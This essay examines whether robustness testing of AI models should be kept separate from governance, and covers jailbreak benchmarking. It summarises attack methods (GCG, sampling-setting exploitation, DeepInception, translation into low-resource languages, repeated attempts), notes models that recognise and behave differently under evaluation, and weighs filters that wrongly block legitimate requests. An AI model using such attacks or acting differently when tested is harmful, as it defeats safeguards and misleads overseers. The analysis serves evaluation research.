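The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Machine learning researchers face such a forum for their technical claims, because reviewers check the experiments, but no comparable forum checks claims in a paper's introduction about making hospitals or self-driving cars safer.

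Kou and colleagues argue that three beliefs keep this arrangement in place. One is that social questions fall outside a scientist's role, because scientists have no training in them and cannot predict who will use their work. Kou and colleagues reply that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing, and that outside pressure can improve science. For example, in the 1980s AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used uniform groups of patients, and scientists responded by developing trial designs closer to clinical practice.

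A second belief is that authors could simply delete their social claims. Kou and colleagues doubt this would work, because reviewers and funders would still assume the research was useful. A third belief is that tracing harm back to a research paper is too difficult, so practitioners should deal with the harm. Kou and colleagues answer that it may still be possible to discover causal paths that are unknown today.

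Their argument covers machine learning in general, and they don't measure how often social claims go undefended. But the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised fit the argument well, since those papers claimed to improve security but rarely described a system or an attacker in any detail.

They differ on the remedy. Gilmer and colleagues would let researchers present work on small changes to inputs as a contribution to machine learning, without the claim about security. Kou and colleagues think the work would still make that claim implicitly. Their worry is reasonable in a field whose results companies use quickly, but it goes too far if it means holding researchers responsible for claims they have explicitly disowned. An author who writes that a result comes from a toy problem and isn't evidence that a product is safe has done most of what a reader could ask.

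Kou and colleagues' proposal is more modest than their diagnosis. They suggest that authors treat each social claim as a claim to knowledge and defend it with evidence, perhaps with a diagram linking claim and evidence. In a robustness paper, the diagram might link "this defence protects users of a chatbot" to an attack test, a description of the users and evidence about the attacks they face, so that readers could see if any link was missing.

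### Company money and company data

A company has an obvious motive for keeping test results apart from standards. Readers can argue about whether a published attack success rate is good, but if the company also publishes the highest rate it would accept, courts and journalists can hold it to that number. The evidence that this motive shapes robustness papers is indirect. Kou and colleagues argue that technology companies and government agencies influence what counts as good research through the work they fund. They cite a study of US Department of Defense grant solicitations in which the label "basic research" often obscured military aims.

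Commercial pressure may influence what companies disclose about their own products, but it is a weak explanation for the habits of the whole field. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, university researchers wrote about high-stakes uses almost as rarely as company researchers did, although company funding of universities might account for some of this. Company employees have also written some of the sharpest criticism. Four of the 2018 paper's five authors worked at Google Brain, and two of the 2025 paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

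Lack of access to data is a better-supported explanation. Rando and colleagues point out that many influential language models are closed, and that their developers change them without announcing it. Outside researchers may not know which version of a model they tested or which filters were running with it. They also can't report how a company reviews suspicious accounts, because they can't see that process.

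The missing data can be essential to a decision. Suppose a model has accuracy A₀ on ordinary inputs and R₀ under attack, while a defended version has A₁ and R₁. Defences often reduce ordinary accuracy, so A₁ is lower than A₀ although R₁ is higher than R₀. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, and all errors are equally bad, the defended model makes fewer errors when

q > (A₀ − A₁) / [(A₀ − A₁) + (R₁ − R₀)].

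A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by 5 percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 45 is worth using only if more than 10% of inputs come from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison, from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, in which the break-even share was 7.1%. A third model in the same comparison was not the best choice at any share, even though it was more robust than the undefended model. The company that runs a service may be able to estimate the share of inputs that come from attackers, but an outsider usually can't.

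Lack of access justifies leaving out q, but not the break-even share, which researchers can calculate from their own results and a measurement of the undefended model. It also can't explain what the early image papers left out, since their authors mostly worked with public data and could have found some attackers. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, searched Twitter and found people fooling a phone app that recognises hot dogs.

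### Official mandates

Public bodies that test AI systems may also leave questions out because their governments have told them what to study. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned it to evaluate national security risks and work with companies on voluntary standards. He also complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

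These changes narrowed the harms that each institute was supposed to study, which could explain why its tests cover help with weapons but not discrimination. The changes don't explain why a test of either harm would lack an acceptance threshold. They also came too late to explain the habits of robustness researchers, since Gilmer and colleagues published their criticism years before either institute existed.

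A testing body with a limited mandate can have a good reason to report a measurement without judging whether the result is acceptable. An institute with no power to approve or ban a product might reasonably leave that judgement to a regulator or ministers. But this justification holds only if somebody else is responsible for making the judgement and does so.

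## The case for keeping robustness testing separate

Robustness researchers may have left governance out through habit or lack of data, but keeping it out could still produce better tests. The case for separation draws on the logic of experiments, forty years of argument over toxic chemicals, the ways people game scores and the limits of measurement. Few of the people whose arguments it draws on favour complete separation, and some oppose it.

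### A claim that someone can refute

Carlini and colleagues start from the principle that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could contradict it. "This chatbot is safe to use" is hard to falsify. If an attack succeeds, the developer can reply that no real user would try it, and if it fails, a critic can reply that a cleverer attacker would have succeeded. A more falsifiable claim is that no more than 5% of a set of test pictures change their label when each pixel shifts by up to 8 steps. Anyone with the model can look for counterexamples, and people have to accept any that are found.

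Another argument for separation is that governance questions rarely have such fixed terms. The tolerable failure rate differs between a hospital and a computer game, and may change after an election or a scandal. If the definition of robustness included tolerability, a system could become less robust even though nobody had altered it or discovered a new attack. Researchers would then struggle to compare this year's defences with last year's.

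Comparing two systems also requires an agreed measure. Carlini and colleagues describe two common ones. The first is the average worst-case loss within a fixed budget,

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε,

where x is an ordinary input with correct label y, x′ is an altered version of it, D is the distance between the two, f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The other is the average distance to the nearest successful attack,

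E[ min D(x, x′) ], over all x′ that the model gets wrong.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose an attacker needs a change of 2 steps to fool model A on half the pictures and 20 steps on the rest, but always needs 9 steps to fool model B. Within a budget of 8 steps, A fails on half the pictures and B on none. But the average distance to a successful attack is 11 steps for A and 9 for B. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure and the budget.

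One objection is that somebody has to choose the threat model, and the choice depends on how people will use the system. Carlini and colleagues agree that the purpose of the research shapes the test. Protecting a particular spam detector from attackers who cannot see inside it requires a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. When the purpose is security, they want the threat model to describe a real attacker. A tester who works out who would attack a system, and why, has begun to answer questions about its governance.

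A defender of separation can reply that the terms only need to stay fixed during the test. The claim is equally easy to refute whether a mathematician chose the terms for convenience or a regulator drew them from a list of likely attackers. This is right, but a defender who accepts it can no longer object to considering governance while planning the test. Even an acceptance threshold can make a claim easier to refute. "Fewer than 1% of attacks of this kind succeed" is more precise than "our filter improves safety", and it is just as precise if a regulator chose the 1%.

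The argument more strongly supports keeping regulators from choosing the attacks. Carlini and colleagues want a fixed threat model, but within it they want attackers to adapt to each defence. They consider testing with ready-made attacks to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned those attacks against older defences. For example, some defences distort the gradients that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker may find them by querying the model. If a regulation listed the attacks to run, the results would be easy to compare but would reveal little about new defences.

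### Measuring a risk and accepting it

People who test a system learn how often an attack works. That gives them no special insight into how much harm a hospital or a country should tolerate, and nobody elected them to decide. If testers' opinions about the right decision influence their measurements, people who dislike the decision will also stop trusting the measurements. It therefore seems better for testers to report the risk and let someone accountable for the decision judge whether the risk is acceptable.

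The best-known statement of this division comes from chemical regulation. In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how a hazardous substance would affect people's health, from risk management, which weighs those effects against costs and other considerations to decide what to do. It advised agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two. It warned that if people even suspected that economics or politics had influenced an assessment, the assessment could lose credibility and the decision based on it could lose legitimacy.

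The committee did not recommend putting assessors and decision-makers in separate organisations, or any other particular organisational arrangement. It opposed moving assessment to a body outside the regulatory agencies, as one bill in Congress proposed. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that administrative separation reduced the influence of policy on assessments. The committee also thought that isolating the two groups had drawbacks, because assessors need to know which options an agency is considering to estimate how much exposure each would leave, and decision-makers need to learn from the assessors how good the evidence is.

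The committee preferred procedural safeguards. It recommended that an agency write a detailed assessment before deciding whether to regulate a substance, and that the assessment distinguish its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent scientists should review the assessment, though the agency need not accept their criticisms. Agencies should also follow uniform guidelines on what to assume when data are missing. Robustness testers could adopt similar safeguards without moving to a new organisation, for instance by publishing their threat model and the reasons for it, and inviting outside reviewers.

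William Ruckelshaus, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took a stricter position in the same year. Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991) quotes him as saying that risk assessment must rest on "scientific evidence and scientific consensus only". The committee had concluded that this was impossible, because assessors must make some policy choices when the science is incomplete.

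Later committees kept the distinction but worried that assessors were answering the wrong questions. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies committee report, argued that scientists need to get "the right science" as well as get the science right. Its example was dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1994, the EPA completed a 2,000-page reassessment of dioxin's health risks. The reassessment cost $6 million and drew on an estimated $1 billion of research, but did not settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer. The committee doubted that settling this would have helped much, because officials had to make decisions about incinerators and contaminated land, where dioxin was one of many chemicals and cancer one of many concerns. It wanted affected people to help frame the analysis from the beginning.

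Another committee went further in the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2008). By then, many of the EPA's assessments were taking 10 to 20 years. The committee rejected the idea that assessors should be shielded from the decisions their work would inform, and called it a misinterpretation of the Red Book. It proposed that agencies first identify the problem and the options for dealing with it, then plan and carry out an assessment that can distinguish between those options, and finally choose. The committee acknowledged that considering the options so early was "somewhat at variance" with the 1983 model. But it kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and decision-making, and insisted that decision-makers' preferences must not influence how assessors do their work.

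This history supports letting decision-makers help choose what is tested, but not letting them influence the results. A robustness tester could ask a hospital which failures matter and how many attempts a user would get, then run the test without letting the hospital adjust the results. The history gives little support to testers who never ask what decision their results might serve. The comparison with chemicals is also limited, because dioxin remained the same substance throughout its long reassessment, whereas a company may replace a language model within months. A procedure that took even two years would often assess a product that nobody still used.

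### Whether testers can avoid value judgements

The division between measuring a risk and accepting it assumes that testers can finish their work without deciding which mistakes matter most. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot do this. Their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain. They must therefore decide how strong the evidence needs to be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

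A simple calculation shows where the value judgement enters. Suppose a hypothesis has probability p, wrongly accepting it would cost A, and wrongly rejecting it would cost R. Accepting it has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)A < pR, or equivalently p > A / (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, any probability above 50% is enough to accept it. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad, the probability has to exceed 99%. The evidence for or against the hypothesis affects its probability but can't establish how bad each mistake would be.

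The same problem arises with the guard model that let about 3% of 300 attacks succeed. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.6%. A tester who announces that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed has decided to tolerate the remaining doubt. That decision may be reasonable for a chatbot that writes jokes but reckless for one that answers questions about nerve agents.

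Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave others to act on them. He pointed out that one finding can serve many decisions. Someone who plans to vaccinate children against polio needs more confidence that a batch contains no active virus than someone who plans to use it on animals, so no single decision to accept the hypothesis could suit both. On this account, the tester supplies p, and each user supplies their own A and R. Similarly, a games company and a bank may read the same published robustness score and reach different decisions.

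Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence in something is different from accepting a hypothesis about that degree of confidence. Jeffrey seems right, but his answer covers only the last step of an investigation.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher who revived the debate in 2000, focused on the earlier steps. Scientists have to choose methods and classify evidence before they have any probability to report, and they can make mistakes in both. In one of her examples, a study of dioxin and cancer in rats, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Classifying borderline slides as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, while classifying them as healthy tissue risks missing a real danger.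 The reported probability already depends on these decisions, so a politician who receives it cannot make them again. A robustness tester faces a similar decision when a chatbot gives an attacker a reply that is only half useful.

A follower of Jeffrey could suggest that testers publish results under every reasonable set of choices. This works when there are few choices, but ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions of the result, and someone would still have to decide which choices to vary. The Red Book's guidelines are a more practical remedy. If an accountable body settles the recurring choices publicly and in advance, individual testers can apply them without making a value judgement each time. This preserves the division of labour, but it requires bringing governance into the design of the measurement.

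Douglas's criticism leaves part of the case for separation intact, because she thinks values cannot take the place of evidence. In her view, they can properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, so testers may run more trials if a chatbot could reveal how to make a poison. But testers may not simply report whatever result would do the most good, or record a successful attack as a failure because they want the product to reach customers.

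### Whether separation prevents gaming

When a score brings rewards or penalties, people have a reason to improve the score instead of the thing it is supposed to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) applies his insight to AI oversight. One of its examples is Volkswagen, which adapted its cars to the official emissions test instead of the purpose of the regulation. Its engineers wrote software that recognised when a test was under way and altered the car's performance until the test ended.

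A robustness score that determines whether a company may sell a product could attract the same kind of effort. Supporters of separation can therefore argue that researchers who want scores to remain informative should keep them out of rules.

But developers have reason to game scores even when no rule depends on them, since good scores help them win customers and rank higher. Gasser and colleagues point to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the model's training data. Researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. The policy researcher David Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that developers can also teach to a test by training models on similar questions.

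A score can also mislead without any cheating. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a filter, all of which let through 5% of attacks. It tests each version with a separate set of 300 attacks and publishes the best result. On average, that result will be just under 3% by chance alone, although that version is no better than the others. The company has a reason to do this whether it plans to send the number to a regulator or use it in an advertisement.

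Separation might still remove the largest incentive, since a ban would usually hurt a company more than a poor place in a ranking. But Gasser and colleagues do not compare tests that carry legal consequences with tests that don't, so we can't tell from their essay how much difference separation would make. Removing legal consequences can also weaken the incentive to improve a product. Without a legal limit on emissions, Volkswagen would have had no reason to cheat on the test, but also less reason to build cleaner engines.

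Independence from the official test procedure may offer better protection than independence from rules. Researchers noticed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring its cars on the road, outside the official test. Robustness testers have a similar advantage if they follow Carlini and colleagues in designing attacks after seeing the defence, because the developer then has no known list of attacks to prepare for. Keeping an audit's questions secret also helps, though Manheim notes that this makes the audit harder for the public and policymakers to judge. None of these measures helps much if the testers have their own reasons to please the developer.

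Gasser and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the separation view. They want institutions to govern the tests themselves by regularly checking whether a score still measures what it was meant to measure, using several evaluators with different incentives, and retiring benchmarks after a set date unless someone revalidates them. They compare the current state of AI testing to the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990. Its main mirror was misshapen by just over two microns, and nobody caught the error because the instruments used to confirm its shape were badly calibrated and the telescope's makers, though technically skilled, had no effective independent check on their measurements.

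Gasser and colleagues overstate some of their argument. They treat the decay of every measure as inevitable and write as if benchmark results feed directly into a model's training. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. However, Gasser and colleagues also report evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could distort the results of a secret test too, and cutting the link between the score and the law would not prevent this.

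### Questions that no test can answer

Berman and Cooper (2024), in *On the limits of evaluation*, argue that many of the problems people try to solve by evaluating AI's effects on society are really problems of governance. This is another argument for keeping robustness testing separate. If no measurement can settle a question, adding it to a test produces a number that only looks like an answer. It also gives testers power that nobody meant them to have. On this view, tests should stay narrow, and the other questions should go to people with the authority to decide them.

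*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Indigenous languages to illustrate the problem. An evaluator who finds that a language model works poorly in one of these languages may recommend collecting more data. But some Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about managing their own language data, so that they can pass on their knowledge to later generations, than about access to language technology. Raising the model's score might therefore require data collection that a community objects to. Accuracy and control over one's own language can't be compared in a common unit, and Berman and colleagues argue that the community should lead the decision.

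The long dispute over Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a permanent store for American nuclear waste, followed a similar pattern. By 1996, the government had spent billions of dollars studying the risk of leaks from such stores. The National Academies committee observed that year that many opponents instead questioned the fairness of sending the waste to a region that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear testing facility. The government had also failed to make a convincing case that it needed a permanent store yet. Better estimates of leakage could not resolve either issue.

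The same committee described a waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, where test burns meant to reduce uncertainty only increased the controversy. Some residents feared that by the time the tests were complete, so much money would have been spent on the plant that the government could not refuse it, whatever the results. The same worry could reasonably apply to a company that tests an AI model only after spending heavily to train it.

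Berman and colleagues agree with the separation view that testers should not settle these questions, but they think institutions that can settle them should be in place before anyone relies on the tests. They propose a "governance-first approach", in which affected communities take part in decisions and evaluations provide some of the information. Without such arrangements, they warn, evaluation tools may serve researchers and developers more than the people affected.

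A supporter of separation can accept this and still keep the tests narrow, since a well-run public body could commission an attack test and make its own decision about the result. The criticism also applies less to robustness tests than to the broad catalogues of social harms that concern Berman and colleagues. They argue that social impacts depend on context and that people cannot weigh some of them against each other, but a tester can still find out whether a particular attack gets past a particular filter. They also suggest, as a deliberate provocation, that governance and monitoring may work better than prediction, but they do not test this idea or develop it into practical recommendations.

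The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring how resilient societies are to advanced AI, addresses this criticism. It suggests that affected communities could deliberate over which risks to include and which to prioritize. Specialists could still do the measuring, but they would no longer decide alone what to measure.

### The metal rod

Manheim has also argued that a model is unsafe if its developer releases it without showing that it meets a relevant safety standard for a stated use. One reader objected with the example of a metal rod that meets the safety standard for a particular car part. If the identical rod were used in a world where nobody had written such a standard, most people would say the car was just as safe.

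The case for separation rests on the intuition that robustness depends only on the system and the changes it faces. A rod breaks under a certain load whether or not a committee has decided what load is acceptable, and an engineer can measure that load. Similarly, a filter stops the same attacks the day before a standard takes effect as the day after. If that is right, testers can measure robustness without waiting for a standard.

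The reader who proposed the example thought that using the rod would be more sensible with the standard than without it. Without the standard, putting the rod in a car would be foolish, even though the rod might be perfectly strong. A standard can give the builder a good reason to trust an existing rod, although it does not make the rod stronger.

Manheim argues that tests of a language model's safety are meaningless without a standard to test against. Engineers test a product against a specification of what it must and must not do. A rod, for example, might be rated for a certain load over a certain period and range of temperatures, so the same rod may be acceptable at one temperature and unacceptable at another. Language models have no such specification. Their possible uses are varied and uncertain, people keep discovering new kinds of failure, and testers have no agreed list of what to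 check or where the model shouldn't be used.

He is right that calling something safe means little until we know how it will be used, and the rod example already assumes a use by putting the rod in a car. The example also makes testing look easier than it is for AI. Engineers understand how metal fails, so testing the rod at 20°C gives good evidence of how it will behave at 25°C. A language model that has resisted a thousand attacks may still fail against a new kind of attack.

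But tests can be meaningful without a standard. An engineer who discovers that a rod snaps under 300 kilograms can compare this with the load she expects, even if no official standard exists. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim takes the milder position that even bad evaluations provide some information, and that policymakers are much better off with them than without evidence. He adds that information is, formally, worthless if it changes nobody's actions. For evaluations to be valuable, companies need a clear framework, either their own or a legal one, for what to do with the results.

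Decision theory makes this condition precise. Suppose a builder has a rod with a 10% chance of being too weak. A failure would cost her $1,000, and a stronger rod would cost $50. Without a test, she buys the stronger rod, because using the original has an expected cost of $100. A perfectly reliable test would let her buy the stronger rod only if she needs it, which reduces her expected cost to $5, so the test is worth up to $45. If she would use the original rod whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing, because her expected cost would be $100 either way.

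The builder can benefit from the test without an official standard, but only if she is willing to act on the result. If a company would release its chatbot at any attack success rate, measuring that rate doesn't help it decide whether to release. Publishing the result might still help other people, because customers can compare it with the results for other chatbots and buy one of those instead.

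## The policy choices inside a robustness score

Supporters of the integration view argue that before a robustness score can be produced, somebody has to decide which failures count and how hard an attacker may try, and that these are partly decisions about acceptable harm. They therefore doubt that robustness testers can work like an engineer who reports the load at which a metal rod snaps and leaves others to decide what load is acceptable. Anyone who relies on the score also relies on those earlier decisions, often without knowing what they were.

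### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

The argument is easiest to follow for ordinary accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could do about as well by calling every mole harmless. If two moles in every thousand were melanomas, that program would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every melanoma.

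The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that developers have to make four choices before they can claim to have reached that level: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on and what result to accept. In their view, each choice involves both technical and moral judgement.

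The choice of metric matters because accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. A developer who considers a missed melanoma worse could report recall, the share of melanomas that the system finds, or give each missed melanoma a larger penalty. Setting that penalty assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service on a single scale, which some ethicists dispute.

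Recall usually has to be balanced against precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The F-score combines the two into one number, with a parameter, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision. Because β's effect is not proportional, readers who see only the F-score will struggle to work out how each was weighted. Reporting recall and precision separately is clearer, but the developer then needs a threshold for each. A developer who requires 99% recall and accepts 20% precision is favoring recall, much as an F-score weighted heavily toward recall would.

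The test data should represent the patients on whom doctors will use the system. Developers often try to keep the proportions of certain groups the same in the training and test data. With a limited number of images, they can't do this for every combination of characteristics, so someone has to choose which characteristics to keep in proportion. A test set might contain the right shares of women and of black patients, but too few black women to reveal a failure among them.

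The acceptable result depends on what the system is used for. If a hospital replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients with the app, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform the dermatologists. They might accept less from an app that only supplements visits to a family doctor. Comparing an app with dermatologists still requires deciding whether the standard should be the average dermatologist or the best one.

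### What changes when someone attacks

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't extend their analysis to robustness, but most of it applies there too. Robust accuracy also counts every error equally, and someone still has to decide what score is good enough. A bank could even compare its chatbot with its call-centre staff, since fraudsters deceive both.

The choice of data applies easily to natural robustness, where testers must decide which hospitals, scanners or kinds of weather to include. Choosing data for attacks is harder, because attackers look for whatever works and change their methods when it stops working. A representative sample of last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers at least specify the distribution of harmful goals from which they draw their requests. Without this, they warn, comparing types of harm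 may be like comparing a beginner's test in one subject with a graduate exam in another. A higher attack success rate for adult content than for hate speech might only mean that the adult content requests were easier.

Balancing can matter more for a safeguard than for a skin cancer app, because harmful requests may be a tiny share of all requests. In an invented example, users send a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 legitimate ones in a month. Filter A would miss 2% of the harmful requests and block 8% of the legitimate ones, while Filter B would miss 5% and block 1%.

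| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 50 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 5% |
| Accuracy over all requests | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 97% |

Filter A has a lower attack success rate, but filter B has higher accuracy. Choosing A over B stops 30 more harmful requests but blocks 7,000 more legitimate ones. A is better only if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly blocking about 233 legitimate ones (7,000 divided by 30).

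Each metric in the table implies an answer to that question. Accuracy gives a miss and a wrongful block equal weight, while the attack success rate doesn't count wrongful blocks. Balanced accuracy averages the filter's accuracy on harmful requests and its accuracy on legitimate ones. Since there are 100 times as many legitimate requests, one miss lowers the score as much as 100 wrongful blocks. Someone who picks balanced accuracy because it is a standard metric has chosen this weighting, perhaps without noticing.

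The break-even figure also depends on who uses the service. With H harmful and L legitimate requests, A is better if one miss is worse than

(0.08 − 0.01)L / (0.05 − 0.02)H

wrongful blocks. If there were 10,000 harmful requests instead of 1,000, the figure would fall from 233 to 23. And a single exchange rate treats all misses as equally bad. A rate of 233 seems far too high if the filter lets through rude jokes, and far too low if it lets through instructions for making a nerve agent.

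### How many attempts an attacker gets

Attack success rates also depend on how many times the attacker may try. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. The limit on attempts is a rule of the service, so engineers can't discover it by examining the model.

Suppose one company's filter lets through 1% of attempts, and the company allows a hundred attempts. A second company's filter lets through 5%, but it closes an account after ten attempts. An attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the first service and a 40% chance against the second. The second service is safer despite its weaker filter, provided that attackers can't easily open new accounts.

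The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. A filter might let through 1% of attempts because every harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, or because it always lets through one request in a hundred and always stops the rest. These two filters would have the same score on a test with one attempt per request. After a hundred attempts at each request, the first would have let through about 63% of the requests at least once, and the second still only 1%.

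Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often compare attack success rates without allowing for such differences. In their analysis, each rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. They say two rates can support a claim that one system is safer or one attack stronger if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its probability. A medical trial that compared survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it recruited.

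One of their examples is a study by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2, Meta's language model. One attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. The other, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The study reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that the second was more effective. But it used one response per request for GCG, while for Generation Exploitation it generated eight responses under each of 49 settings and used another program to pick the most promising of the 392. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent responses have a 98% chance of including at least one success. We therefore can't tell from these two rates which attack is stronger.

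Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves mattered. They sent the same 100 requests to Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each under each setting. On the larger of the two chat models they tried, about 20% of single responses succeeded under nearly every setting, and the rate changed noticeably only at the highest values of temperature, the main control on randomness. However, the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance is often enough for an attacker with 49 tries. The pattern was less clear on the smaller model, where single responses also succeeded more often as the temperature rose.

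Chouldechova and colleagues also questioned whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the same request. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attacks with 160 harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent those requests unaltered to the smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best attack in the original study had achieved 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges of success, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that any new attack that gets many tries should have to beat plain repetition.

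Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found similar effects with eight attacks on three small open models. They also sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests without using any attack. None succeeded when sent once, but when they sent each request a hundred times, a second language model, acting as the judge, counted half of the requests as successes for the attacker. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

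Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. On a model called Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request initially led DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, by 32 percentage points. The rewording attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, and DeepInception only one. After Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five, DeepInception led by 50 points. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole change. They do not claim that the differences are statistically significant, but a swing this large in tests with 50 requests is unlikely to be chance.

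A researcher can fix an unfair comparison between two attacks by giving both the same number of attempts, without consulting a regulator, but must still choose that number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that some attacks gain more from extra attempts than others, so the better attack with one attempt can be the worse one with many. Someone choosing a safeguard for a real service would want the attacks tested with as many attempts as the service will allow.

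### What counts as a harmful reply

Testers also need a definition of harm. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of the requests, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

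They examined the ten requests about political activities more closely, comparing them with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several borderline cases depended on the meaning of "facilitate". The policy prohibited users from performing or facilitating political lobbying, so someone had to decide whether a vague outline of how to build a lobbying tool would count. Other requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. How many of those successes were real violations depends on how one reads the policy, which OpenAI has since revised several times.

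Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for success, which specifies what counts as harmful, from the judge that applies it during a test. The integration view's argument applies to the choice of criterion, which is partly a policy decision, but not to whether the judge applies the criterion correctly, which is a factual question.

A judge's mistakes can make two equally safe systems look different. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one response per request, the expected attack success rate is

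TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet the success rates expected from the judge's labels are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. The judge recognises 76% of real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both. Testers need to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake on each system.

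Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attack, the scores were 64% and 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy. They translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and two other languages with few speakers online, then translated the replies back into English. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a common refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. They also read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

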